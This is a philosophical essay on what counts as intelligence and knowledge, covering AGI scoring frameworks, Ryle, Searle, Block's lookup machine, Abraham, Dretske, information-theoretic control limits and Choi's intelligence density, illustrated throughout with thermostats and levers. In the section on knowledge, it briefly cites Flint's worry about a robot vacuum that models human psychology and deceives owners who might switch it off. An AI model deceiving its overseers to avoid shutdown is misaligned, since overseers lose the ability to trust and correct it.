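When every leading model scores close to 100% on a test, the scores barely vary and the test no longer contributes to a factor. In *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025), all the models got perfect scores for crystallized ability. The paper puts the chance of eight models doing this by guessing on a 50-item test at about 1 in 10¹²⁰, and treats the result as a sign that the measurement has failed. But that probability only rules out guessing. The models probably knew the answers, and the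 test was too easy to tell them apart.

### A list of human abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its abilities. They take ten areas of ability from CHC theory, a psychometric model, weight each at 10%, and test whether a system can do the tasks in each. They leave out physical skills and the sense of touch because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs.

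| Area (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

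This score doesn't depend on how a system compares with others of its kind, so a thermostat would get 0% rather than an undefined result. CHC theory came from studying how people differ, but Hendrycks and colleagues use it as a checklist of what people can do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* counts the fixed list as a strength, because a developer can't pass by excelling only in a few favourable areas. Choosing the tasks and weights still requires judgement.

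The scores are old by the standards of AI. Hendrycks and colleagues' web page for the definition still listed only these two models in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), published in November, relies on the same figures. Newer models would almost certainly do better. GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback, which recent models do in games. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one capability index, gave GPT-4 about 126 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, about 162. The index uses a different scale, so nobody can convert it into an AGI score.

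The score of zero for storing memories is harder to update. A model can keep notes in files and consult them months later, but Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that putting large amounts of text in a model's working memory can hide its lack of long-term memory, but becomes inefficient over days or weeks. They suggest giving the system a part that keeps adjusting its weights as it gains experience. Requiring this of every system seems too strict, since a person who relies on a diary still has a way of keeping what they learn. But someone who had to look up every event of the previous day would have a serious impairment.

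Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system that retains nothing should get partial credit for general intelligence. With equal weights, 90% on speed adds nine points to the total even if memory is at zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also criticises the simple average. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 zero overall because its memory score is zero. That seems too harsh, since the same rule would give a deaf person zero overall for scoring zero on auditory processing. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the total can mislead, and recommend publishing the ten scores as well.

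### Whether the tests measure the same thing in a machine

A more basic objection is that a test can be valid for people and still measure something else in a machine. IQ tests include digit recall because people who remember digits well tend to reason well, but a tape recorder can repeat a thousand digits perfectly without being able to reason. *The Catastrophic Paradox* takes this objection furthest. It attributes any general factor in language models to causes such as training data, model design and question wording, and concludes that the factor has nothing in common with human g. But the paper asserts this more than it demonstrates it, and human g may also have several causes, including education.

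The usual reply is that a broad set of tests exposes a tape recorder, since it fails nearly everything else. This is less convincing for a language model, which may have met similar questions in training across all ten areas. A better reply is that researchers can check what a score predicts for machines, as psychologists did for people. If models that do well on a reasoning test also do well on new reasoning problems, the test measures something useful in them, even if they solve the problems differently from people. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording questions and using similar but distinct ones to catch models that have only memorized the answers.

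Four scholars at the University of California San Diego, from philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science, argue that current language models already count as general intelligence by reasonable standards, as Johnson reports. Google DeepMind has proposed a more gradual approach, described in *Gubernaut* (2026). It divides general intelligence into ten faculties, tests each with questions kept out of training, and compares the results with the range of human scores. The framework doesn't depend on how a system works inside. It identifies learning as one of the faculties that most lack good tests.

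## The case for requiring understanding or judgement

Google DeepMind's framework and Legg and Hutter's formula are both based on what a system does, regardless of how it works inside. Several philosophers object that a system can produce the right output every time and still have no intelligence, though they disagree about what it lacks.

### The clock and the seal

The philosopher Ryle (1949) argues in *The Concept of Mind* that being intelligent requires applying criteria, not just satisfying them. He notes that a well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal performs its tricks flawlessly, but people don't call either intelligent. They reserve the word for whoever made the clock or trained the seal.

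According to Ryle, a person who applies criteria is ready to detect and correct lapses, to repeat and improve on successes, and to profit from other people's examples. This readiness is a disposition, a fact about what somebody would do in various circumstances, so a single performance may not reveal it. A parrot can make the same remark as a wit, and a clumsy man can trip just as a clown does. But the clown trips on purpose, after much rehearsal, when the children can see him and without hurting himself.

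Ryle also argues against the idea that acting intelligently always means considering a rule and then following it. A chess player who knows a hundred sound rules still has to pick one that suits the position. If picking it sensibly required a further rule, the player would have to pick that rule sensibly too, and so on without end. So at some point people must act intelligently without consulting a rule. This counts against the acquire-and-apply definition only if applying knowledge means looking up a fact. Ryle could accept the *Compact Oxford English Dictionary* version of the definition, which adds skills.

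The seal also raises a difficulty for people who treat learning as the test of intelligence, because it presumably learned its tricks and Ryle still doesn't call it intelligent. He seems to assume that drill leaves an animal with a fixed routine. But a real seal that drops a ball, retrieves it and balances it better the next time has corrected a lapse and improved, so Ryle may underestimate what seals can do.

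### Whether feedback corrects lapses

A thermostat responds when a room gets too cold, but it only appears to meet the first part of Ryle's test, because it can't detect its own lapses. A room that cools because the house loses heat through its walls isn't the thermostat's lapse. The thermostat lapses when heat from an oven next door makes it leave the study cold, or when its badly adjusted dial reads 20 °C while the room stays at 17 °C. It has no second measurement to check the first against, so somebody else has to correct it.

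Ryle's test excludes his own clock, and the lever meets none of it, but it doesn't exclude machines in general. A clock that sets itself by a radio time signal comes closer to meeting it, because it compares its own time with a standard and removes the difference. If it also recorded how fast it drifts and allowed for this between signals, it would improve on its past performance and meet a good part of the test, though only for one narrow task. The models that learned the ARC games meet more of it, since they checked the rules they had written against what had happened and revised the ones that failed.

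### Searle on the thermostat

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, replies to McCarthy's claim that a thermostat can have beliefs. He says that people have beliefs and that thermostats, telephones and adding machines don't, and that the study of the mind starts with facts like these. In his view, any theory that implies that a "hunk of metal on the wall" has beliefs is wrong. He admits that he asserts this without argument.

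Searle then asks what it would take for the thermostat to have real beliefs. A belief has content, such as that the room is cold, and conditions under which it is true. It also has what philosophers call a direction of fit, meaning that a belief ought to match the world, while a desire is for the world to match it. And beliefs can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, rational or superstitious. Searle thinks the thermostat obviously can't have states like this. He is right about anxiety and superstition, but McCarthy could claim that the thermostat's states have some of the other features. If somebody holds a candle under a thermostat in a cold room, it goes into the state that McCarthy calls believing the room is too hot, and one can reasonably call that state false.

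Searle explains that people extend their own purposes to their tools. They build an automatic door to open for them, so they say it "knows" when to open. Searle rejects the idea that such simple devices have a small amount of the understanding people have. He understands English fully and German a little, but he holds that the door and a computer understand nothing.

Searle also warns that if McCarthy is right, "the mind is everywhere", and the theory can't explain what distinguishes a mind from a liver. McCarthy (1980) replies in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* that he never meant that telephones and light switches have beliefs. But he thinks ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is sometimes useful. For example, an adult can tell a child that a candle will fool the thermostat into thinking the room is too hot, and the child will understand. McCarthy compares thermostats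 to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would need a number system just to count sets with one member or none, but it would be odd to leave those numbers out.

McCarthy's reply is fair, and Searle's warning applies much better to the inclusive view. But the reply doesn't meet Searle's main demand that the difference between minds and other things must lie in the things themselves and not in what observers find useful. The Chinese Room thought experiment supports this demand. In it, a man who knows no Chinese follows English instructions for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. His written answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he has no idea what they mean. If he can answer this well without understanding Chinese, a thermostat's switching can't show that it understands anything.

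One reply is that the man is only part of a larger system that does understand. Searle then has him memorise all the instructions, so that there is no system outside him. McCarthy still thinks the process in the man's head could understand Chinese, given certain other conditions, even though the man doesn't. Neither offers a test that would settle this. Searle says a machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain, and that Martians made of different materials might have them. But he doesn't say what those powers are, so his account is hard to apply to anything that resembles a person much less than a dog does.

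### A machine that looks up its replies

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, describes a machine that avoids this problem because everyone can see where its answers come from. He argues against the claim that intelligence, at least in conversation, is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone says. He leaves human judges out of the definition because they are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program imitated a psychiatrist with about 200 lines of code, mostly by picking out key words, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately.

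Block's machine works like this:

1. Programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one side's remarks are all sensible. To keep that side consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
2. Somebody types a remark, A. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second remark, B.
3. The person types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth remark.
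4. This continues until the hour is over.

Ned Block's "Psychologism and Behaviorism" describes a machine that converses by looking up its replies in a stored list of sensible conversations. The list is finite because the vocabulary is limited and so is the amount anyone can type in an hour. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of that pun for that point in the conversation. The machine replies sensibly to everything, yet Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, a view he calls psychologism.

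The machine is a problem for Ryle too. Some of the listed conversations would contain a slip followed by a correction, so the machine would seem ready to correct its lapses. If readiness depends only on what a system would do, the machine really is ready to correct them.

Block denies that his reasoning would credit every computer's intelligence to its programmers. A machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as a child's intelligence belongs to the child even if the parents worked hard to produce it. The machine wouldn't have to work as people do, either. Block would count Martians as intelligent even if psychologists found that they processed information quite differently. He rules out one kind of process and admits that he can't say much about which kinds are good enough.

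A thermostat is not intelligent by this standard, because its designers decided in advance what it would do at every temperature. Block compares his machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are excellent, but they are not evidence that he can play chess.

Legg and Hutter, who don't object to gigantic tables, would reject this conclusion. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, also argues that a system's internal workings are irrelevant. In his version of the example, a computer replaces a person's brain. It looks up each pattern of signals from the senses in a spreadsheet, sends the listed signals to the muscles, and then opens the sheet that the entry specifies. Pelczar holds that a system with the same inputs and outputs as a brain, including those it would have had in other circumstances,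 has the same beliefs. He acknowledges that this is a minority view. Western University's *Is Generative Artificial Intelligence Intelligent?* (2025) likewise reports that philosophers mostly agree that observable behaviour can't settle whether something is intelligent.

### How long the table can last

Nobody could build Block's machine. He supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings. A smaller version stores only one reply to each thing the other person might say, but it would still need 10⁹⁰ replies for the sixth remark, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

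Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, because his opponents are making a claim about what intelligence is, and a single conceivable counterexample refutes such a claim. This seems right, but it shows only that output and intelligence aren't the same thing. If no real system can hold a long conversation by looking up whole replies, then one that does hold a long conversation must be doing something else, so its output is still good evidence about its inner process.

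A separate objection is that a finite list can cover conversations up to any given length, but not conversations of every length. Block replies that people can't go on for ever either, and that nobody could pass a test lasting 500 years. A critic can say that people stop only because they get tired or die, while the machine stops because it has run out of entries. Block concedes this, but points out that the critic is now appealing to mechanisms inside people, which someone who defines intelligence by behaviour alone isn't entitled to do. He also suggests joining the end of each conversation to its beginning after a thousand years, by which time a person would have forgotten how it started.

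There is a simpler way to make a table last, which is to list states rather than whole conversations. McCarthy's thermostat can serve as an example, written as a workbook with two sheets:

| Open sheet | Room too cold | Room OK | Room too hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Start furnace, open "Running" | No change | No change |
| Running | No change | No change | Stop furnace, open "Idle" |

These six entries are enough for any number of winters, because the workbook keeps returning to the same two sheets. If a person's memory can be in only finitely many states, a workbook with a sheet for each state could converse for as long as the person could. So a finite table can be enough for a conversation of any length, at least with a partner whose memory is finite. The obstacle is again size, since a memory of only 1,000 bits, enough for about 125 typed characters, has around 10³⁰¹ possible states.

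### Flowing water

In *What Is Intelligence? On Free Will and Judgment*, column 35 on his website, the Israeli rabbi and philosopher Michael Abraham (2016) goes further than Block and denies that any computer is intelligent. He argues against the common definition of intelligence as the ability to solve problems, using the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, as his example. Physicists can solve these equations exactly only in very simple cases, yet water flows as the equations require over any surface. Abraham argues that if solving hard problems were enough for intelligence, water would be far more intelligent than any physicist, which is absurd.

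A mathematician Abraham knew replied that water solves only one problem, while intelligence needs range. Abraham answers that a lack of range would only make water's intelligence narrow, and he thinks water has none at all. He adds that a bathtub, a river and an ocean with a whale swimming in it are all different problems. This second answer is weak if range means a range of goals, as it does for Legg and Hutter, because the water isn't trying to achieve anything in the bathtub or the ocean.

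It is doubtful that water solves even one problem. When somebody at a later lecture, *Artificial Intelligence*, objected that the equations only describe the flow, Abraham replied that the flow is the function that satisfies the equations, and that solving them means finding that function. But water, like the rock that Greer throws into a lake, can't get anything wrong. When ketchup doesn't flow as the ordinary Navier-Stokes equations predict, physicists use different equations for it. A computer that simulates a river can get the answer wrong, because an engineer wants to know what the real river will do. Water only obeys a law unless somebody uses it to find something out, for instance by building a scale model of a harbour in a tank.

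A standard of success is enough to separate water from a computer without mentioning free will, even if that standard still comes from the engineer, as Abraham would say.

### Free judgement

Abraham thinks the important difference between water and an intelligent being is judgement rather than consciousness. If a process solves a problem mechanically, being aware of the process adds nothing to the solution, just as watching basketball doesn't make somebody an athlete. In his view, an intelligent being freely chooses how to tackle a problem, and its intelligence is the degree to which its free choices match the correct ones. The concept of low intelligence doesn't apply to something that can't choose freely, and neither does any other level of intelligence, much as a blind person sees nothing at all rather than seeing black.

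In the later lecture he makes consciousness a second requirement, because a free choice somebody made unconsciously wouldn't be their judgement. He uses a geometrical puzzle to explain why imitation isn't enough. Somebody who crosses a square park with sides of 100 m from corner to corner, walking only north and east, covers 200 m. The more often they turn, the more the route looks like the diagonal, which is about 141 m long, but its length is always 200 m.

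When a computer solves a problem, Abraham credits its programmer. A reader objected, in *Neural Networks and Intelligence*, that a network can learn to beat everyone at chess by playing against itself, even though its programmer knows only the rules. Abraham first credited the programmer and the people who developed the theory of neural networks. When pressed, he conceded that the network's ability might come from nothing. If it does, the programmer didn't already have it. Block's way of assigning credit works better here, because nobody thought of the network's moves in advance.

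Abraham's condition also has odd results for people. He doubts that a brilliant footballer shows high intelligence if the right pass simply comes to him. Ryle would disagree, since a witty person who can't give a recipe for jokes is still clever. Ryle's regress applies if intelligence always requires choosing a method first, because one can choose a method well or badly, and choosing intelligently would then require an earlier choice. Abraham can stop the regress by saying that the choice is intelligent in itself, but then it is unclear why the footballer's pass can't be.

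A definition might be worth accepting despite these drawbacks if it predicted what machines will never do. In a 2017 comment under the column, Abraham wrote that people can invent methods for new kinds of problems and that computers can't. The best models have since worked out unfamiliar games without instructions. When a reader asked for a prediction in *A Practical Difference in the Definition of Intelligence*, he replied that it depended on whether human thought works like a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. He was inclined to think it doesn't, but he didn't name a task that machines would never be able to do. In the later lecture, he expects machines to be able to imitate everything people do, so we could no longer detect the difference from performance.

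### If determinism is true

Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. If it is true, nobody chooses freely in Abraham's sense, and by his definition no human being has intelligence. Randomness wouldn't make a choice free either, because he distinguishes a free choice from a chance event, so a thermostat with a random switch would be no closer to having judgement.

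Abraham accepts this consequence and uses it to argue against determinism. He argues that if determinism is true, there is no intelligence, but people are plainly intelligent, so determinism is false. The neuroscientist Haim Sompolinsky, who once taught Abraham, reportedly holds that people are deterministic. Abraham says that Sompolinsky is highly intelligent but mistaken, and that he used free choice to reach this view.

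The argument is valid, but a reader pointed out under the column that one can equally keep determinism and reject the definition. Abraham replied that a determinist has no other definition that excludes water. He also gave the example of a sleeping man whose hand happens to write out the solution to a difficult equation. He said that this surely isn't intelligence either, so it must lack something that only free judgement can supply.

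Determinists can explain both cases without appealing to freedom. The sleeper's hand would have made the same marks whatever the equation was, while an awake mathematician would have written something else for a different equation. As for water, the reader suggested that an intelligent process predicts what will happen using a representation much simpler than the information it takes in, which water doesn't do. Wang's definition also excludes water, because water has no goals and doesn't adapt.

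Abraham also doesn't check whether people are free before he calls them intelligent. He told another reader that he assumes Einstein wasn't a machine, as he does with everyone. If physicists proved that brains are deterministic, Einstein would still have been far better at physics than a sleeping man or a river, and people would keep calling him intelligent.

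## Whether a thermostat or a lever has knowledge

Searle and Abraham require beliefs and free choices, but neither appears in the argument for the inclusive view. Its second premise is that a system acquires and applies knowledge whenever an input sets a state in the system and that state affects an output. Whether this is true depends on what counts as knowledge, and proposals range from a bare correlation to a belief backed by good reasons.

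### Correlation

On the weakest account, one thing has knowledge of another if their states correlate. Information theory measures this in bits. The mutual information between two variables is the number of bits that one tells about the other:

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y).

Here H(X) is the entropy of X, or the uncertainty about it. To calculate it, one multiplies the probability of each possible state by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, adds up the results and changes the sign. H(X, Y) is the uncertainty about X and Y together.

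Suppose somebody either pushes a lever hard enough to raise a stone or doesn't push at all, with equal probability. The push and the lever's position each have 1 bit of entropy. Together they also have only 1 bit, because the lever is up exactly when somebody pushes it. Their mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. A thermostat's contact likewise carries 1 bit about whether the room is cold, if cold and warm are equally likely. If correlation is knowledge, both devices have knowledge and premise 2 is true.

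However, mutual information is symmetric, so the weather carries as many bits about a thermometer as the thermometer carries about the weather. Since nobody thinks the weather knows about thermometers, mutual information alone is not enough for knowledge.

Alex Flint, an independent researcher, tried to define knowledge in purely physical terms in a series of posts on the online forum LessWrong. He had a practical reason. If a robot vacuum cleaner had built a detailed model of human psychology, its owners might want to switch it off, but they couldn't rely on its answers if it was deceiving them. In *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, Flint (2021) rejects mutual information as a definition of knowledge because almost everything has it. Light that bounces off the Earth leaves microscopic traces on a rock in orbit, so the rock gains an enormous amount of mutual information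 with human affairs.

One reader replied that the rock does have this knowledge, since someone who examined it closely enough for long enough could recover the information. Another reader asked how knowledge could then ever be absent, and the first answered that an object lacks knowledge of a particular fact if nothing relates the object to that fact. A defender of the inclusive view could consistently adopt this position, but it doesn't resolve the case of the vacuum cleaner. Flint wants to distinguish a machine that has merely recorded videos of people from one that could act on an understanding of them, and both have plenty of mutual information with human behaviour.

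He also tried counting only the information in a system's digital states, such as the zeros and ones in a computer. This excludes the traces on the rock, but a camera that records everything would then count as knowing more than a person who forgets most of what they see but can work out what will happen next. Requiring the record to be simple doesn't solve the problem either. Flint points out that somebody could carve the Moon's path over many nights into a piece of wood. The carving would be a very simple record, but it wouldn't be useful in the way a textbook on Newtonian mechanics is.

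### Knowledge that guides action

Premise 2 requires slightly more than correlation, because the state must also shape an output. Flint (2021), in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, considers a stronger version, on which a system gains knowledge as its actions become fitted to its particular surroundings. One test is to imagine suddenly moving the system somewhere else. If it has built up knowledge of its old surroundings, it should do worse in the new ones than if it had been there from the start.

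Flint's example is a go-kart that uses a camera to plan its way round a bend. If somebody froze the world and replaced a right-hand bend with a left-hand one, the go-kart would take the new bend badly because it would already be partly committed to turning right. A cruder go-kart that drives straight until it hits a wall and then corrects its course would do equally well on either bend, so it has accumulated no knowledge of the bend. Recording everything it senses on a hard drive would greatly increase its mutual information with the track, but it would still do equally well on either bend.

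An ordinary thermostat resembles the crude go-kart. If somebody carries it from a cold room to a warm one, its strip takes a few minutes to warm up, and then it works as if it had always been there. So it has at most a few minutes' worth of accumulated knowledge. A lever has none. A thermostat that has learned one family's timetable does have some, because it would do worse in another family's house, at least for the first few weeks. The test contradicts premise 2, because in the ordinary thermostat and the lever, too, an input sets a state that shapes an output.

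Flint gives up this definition because of a case in which a ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coast, but the ship sinks before anyone uses the map. No action ever depended on the map, yet it would be strange to deny that the crew was gaining knowledge. This objection may not be decisive, because the test already concerns what a system would do in surroundings it never enters. One could also ask what the crew would have done if the ship had survived. The definition would then cover the map, but only because somebody could have used it to steer, and it would still give no reason to say that the lever has knowledge.

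A reader of the post suggested treating a lack of knowledge as a limit on choice. A medieval smith who can't tell two kinds of iron apart has to treat them the same, even if he would do better to treat them differently. A heater that is always on is limited in the same way, since it can't treat a cold room differently from a comfortable one. A thermostat can, and one can calculate how much difference this makes.

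### What a thermostat does with one bit

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much feedback can achieve. Let X be the initial state of whatever somebody wants to control, and C the state of the controller. Then

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X; C).

ΔH(closed) is the number of bits of uncertainty about the system that a controller with feedback removes, and ΔH(open) is the most that a controller could remove without sensing anything. ΔH(closed) can exceed ΔH(open) by at most the number of bits the controller gathers. The proof treats the system, the controller and their surroundings as a closed whole with constant total entropy, so uncertainty about the system can fall only if entropy rises elsewhere or the controller uses up some of its correlation with the system.

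Suppose a room is equally likely to be cold or comfortable, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about its state. Running the heater for an hour makes a cold room comfortable and a comfortable room hot. Leaving it off changes nothing. The table compares four controllers.

| Controller | A cold room ends up | A comfortable room ends up | Bits gathered | Bits removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heater always off | Cold | Comfortable | 0 | 0 |
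| Heater always on | Comfortable | Hot | 0 | 0 |
| Thermostat | Comfortable | Comfortable | 1 | 1 |
| Thermostat wired backwards | Cold | Hot | 1 | 0 |

The heater that is always on warms the room but leaves two equally likely outcomes, so there is still 1 bit of uncertainty. The thermostat leaves only one outcome, so it removes one bit of uncertainty by using one bit of information, which is the most the limit allows. Tossing a coin to decide whether to run the heater would be worse than either fixed setting. The room would be comfortable half the time, cold a quarter of the time and hot a quarter of the time, which is 1.5 bits of uncertainty.

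A thermostat wired backwards shows that correlation isn't enough for knowledge. It gathers as much information as an ordinary one but removes no uncertainty. Its contact correlates perfectly with the temperature, and this affects what the heater does, but nobody in the house benefits.

A less reliable thermostat falls between the two. If it misreads the room one time in ten, it gathers 0.53 bits of information. The room is then comfortable 90% of the time, cold 5% and hot 5%, which leaves 0.57 bits of uncertainty. The thermostat has removed 0.43 bits, slightly less than it gathered.

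However, reducing uncertainty doesn't always take information. Opening all the windows when it is 5 °C outside will bring every room to about 5 °C without any measurement. In an example from Touchette and Lloyd, a controller can either flip a two-state system or leave it alone. They note that feedback is necessary there only because neither action turns two states into one. The same is true of the heater in the table. Less uncertainty also isn't always better. An air conditioner that ran only in comfortable rooms would make every room cold, which would remove the whole bit of uncertainty but leave everyone uncomfortable. So a controller with knowledge in this sense must also use it for a goal, as the stricter reading of "apply" requires.

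Suppose a stone is equally likely to lie on the ground or on a block 10 cm high, and somebody wants it at 10 cm. A lever that always raises the stone by 10 cm leaves it at either 10 cm or 20 cm, just as the heater that is always on leaves two possible temperatures. A person who looks first and pushes the lever only if the stone is on the ground removes this one bit of uncertainty, but the person gathered the information and the lever only carried out the push. Unlike the thermostat's contact, which carries information about the room it controls, the lever's position carries information about the push.

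The stone's weight bends the lever's bar, so the bar does gather information about the stone, but it can't use this information to choose a different action. A lever that opened the furnace's fuel valve when the room was cold would gather a bit of information and use it, but it would then be part of a thermostat. So the two devices differ in how somebody has connected them to their surroundings, which their identical lists of inputs and outputs don't show.

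The thermostat's knowledge in this sense is very limited. The house cools again, so the uncertainty returns and the thermostat needs a new bit for each decision. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to other measures of cost. But the original result doesn't cover everything a learner can do with information, and *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a longer paper by Touchette and Lloyd, leaves controllers that use memory, learning and adaptation to future work.

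### What a state is for

The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to explain how knowledge could arise from information without assuming a mind that interprets it. His *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983) uses a stricter notion of information than mutual information. A signal carries the information that a room is cold only if the probability that the room is cold is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 without the signal. A probability of 0.94 isn't enough. If somebody draws a ball at random from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, they can't know without looking that it is red.

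The thermostat that misreads the room one time in ten therefore never carries the information that the room is cold, although it gathers 0.53 bits. Few real devices could meet this standard if every conceivable failure counted. Dretske answers that when we say a signal carries information, we always take some conditions as fixed, such as that nobody has tampered with the instrument. In an ordinary house, then, a thermostat's closed contact can carry the information that the room is cold, but in the study behind the oven, an open contact doesn't carry the information that the room is warm, because the oven is often on.

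Dretske defines knowledge, at least perceptual knowledge, as belief caused by information. Suppose a friend has agreed to knock three times quickly, pause, and knock three times again. A listener knows the friend has arrived if this pattern causes that belief, but not if any knock would have caused it and other people might have knocked. The same knocks may frighten a fly, but the information that the friend has arrived doesn't cause its fright, because any similarly loud knocks would have frightened it.

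Carrying information isn't enough for belief, since thermometers, voltmeters and radios also do it. Dretske adds that a system must discard what is irrelevant. A person who recognises an apple ignores its exact size, its colour and the bowl it lies in. A computer that passed on everything it received would recognise nothing and be only "a sophisticated transducer", a device that converts one signal into another. But this requirement doesn't exclude the thermostat, which responds the same way to a room at 12 °C and one at 17 °C. It doesn't clearly exclude the lever either, because the stone rises at any push above 245 N. Dretske excludes both by also requiring that the internal states that make up beliefs acquired their role of carrying information through learning.

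His later book *Explaining Behavior* relies on the idea of function. The philosopher Stephen Stich, Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, summarises it as follows. One state indicates another if it would not have occurred without it, as smoke indicates fire. Indicators are everywhere, and most of them do nothing with what they indicate. An indicator becomes a representation when it acquires the function of indicating something, and this can happen in at least two ways:

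- **A designer gives it the function.** The strip in a thermostat bends with temperature, so an engineer connects it to a furnace to make use of this. The strip then represents the temperature.
- **The system's own learning gives it the function.** A rat gets food for pressing a bar when a light is on. Some state of the rat's brain already indicated the light, but it had no connection with pressing bars. Conditioning makes the state cause the pressing because of what it indicates. The state then represents the light, and Dretske counts it as a belief, or at least the beginnings of one.

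On this account, a thermostat represents the temperature but has no beliefs about it, and therefore no knowledge in Dretske's sense. Function, unlike correlation, also explains how a thermostat can be wrong. When a candle heats the thermostat's metal strip in a cold room, the strip still indicates its own temperature, but it misrepresents the room's temperature because engineers put it there to indicate that.

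Whether a bar on a pivot represents anything depends on why somebody put it there. The bar in a pair of scales represents which pan is heavier, because its maker wants its tilt to indicate that. An ordinary lever's position indicates the push on it, but the lever represents nothing because nobody chose it for that reason. A thermostat's strip also represents nothing when it is lying in a drawer, though it still bends with the temperature exactly as it did in the thermostat.

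Stich doubts that functions can settle exactly what a state represents. The rat's brain state indicates that the light is on, that the experimenter has closed a switch, and that pressing the bar will produce food. He sees no way to decide which of these the state has the function of indicating. He also describes birds that have learned to avoid foul-tasting monarch butterflies. A harmless lookalike, the viceroy, is common at one end of their region and absent at the other. Somewhere in the middle, it becomes unclear whether a bird's state indicates monarchs or butterflies of either kind.

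The thermostat has the same problem. Its strip might represent its own temperature, the air around it, the room, or a need for heat. When the thermostat behind the oven leaves the study cold, it makes a mistake if the strip represents the room, but not if the strip represents its own temperature. One can at least ask the engineer what the strip is for, which isn't possible with the rat. Godfrey-Smith (1992) argues more generally in *Indication and adaptation* that Dretske's attempt to explain representation by combining correlation with function fails, although parts of the failure suggest how to build a better theory.

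The appeal to learning is also open to question. Of the two thermostats with the same timetable, one learned it and the other left the factory with it. Their states cause the same actions, but on Dretske's account only the first could have the beginnings of a belief. He can defend this by pointing out that the first device's state causes the action because of what happened to that device, while the second's does so because of what an engineer knew. This distinction is reasonable for explaining behaviour but less convincing as a test of what each device knows, since the household could rely on both equally.

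### A method that covers new cases

Kang-Sin Choi, of Ewha Womans University in Seoul, ignores how a system got its abilities. In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, he asks how much a system can do compared with how much it takes to describe it. He defines intelligence density as

log₂ N / C,

where N is the number of independent outputs that the system can produce in response to different inputs, and C is the length of its description in bits. Two outputs are independent if having one doesn't help to give a shorter description of the other.

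A rock scores about zero because its responses are almost entirely predictable from one another. A river does too, since water flows down a 31° slope almost exactly as it flows down a 30° slope. An XOR gate is a circuit that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Choi gives it two independent outputs and about 4 bits of structure, so its density is log₂ 2 / 4 = 0.25.

Choi reserves "knowing" for systems whose number of independent outputs grows without limit while their description stays the same length, so he doesn't say that the gate knows anything. Long multiplication qualifies. It needs about 700 bits for a table of single-digit products and about 100 bits for rules such as carrying. There are about 10²ⁿ pairs of n-digit numbers to multiply, so the density is about 6.6n / 800, which grows with n. A table of ready-made answers has to get longer to cover more cases, so its density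 falls towards zero. Even when limited to 100-word conversations, Block's conversation machine has a density of about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.

Choi uses this to answer Searle. The Chinese Room could be asked to multiply any of infinitely many pairs of numbers. A finite rulebook can't list all the answers, so it must contain a general method, and Choi thinks knowing consists in having such a method. Searle could accept this account of the rulebook and still deny that having the method amounts to understanding Chinese.

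A circuit that adds n-digit binary numbers falls between the table and the method. It gives correct sums, but adding longer numbers takes more gates, so its density stays roughly constant. Choi says that it computes without knowing. This is surprising because the circuit and a general method for addition give the same answers over any limited range.

With one bit for each row, the thermostat's two-row table of inputs and outputs has a density of log₂ 2 / 2 = 0.5, twice that of the XOR gate. Long multiplication doesn't reach 0.5 until the numbers have 61 digits. Using the six-entry table for McCarthy's thermostat lowers the density to about 0.17. Neither figure means much by itself because, as Choi acknowledges, the value depends on how one describes the system. He relies on whether the density grows. The thermostat handles a fixed set of situations, so its density can't grow, and it doesn't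 know anything in his sense.

The lever can be written as the same two-row table, which would also give it a density of 0.5. But it could equally be treated like the river, because a push of 301 N raises the stone almost exactly as a push of 300 N does. Its outputs would then count as a single response, and its density would be about zero. The independence condition doesn't settle which description is right. It is also hard to apply to outputs as short as a single bit, because Choi measures description length only up to a constant that depends on the reference machine. That constant can be larger than the description length of a single bit, so counting on and off as independent is more of a convention than a result.

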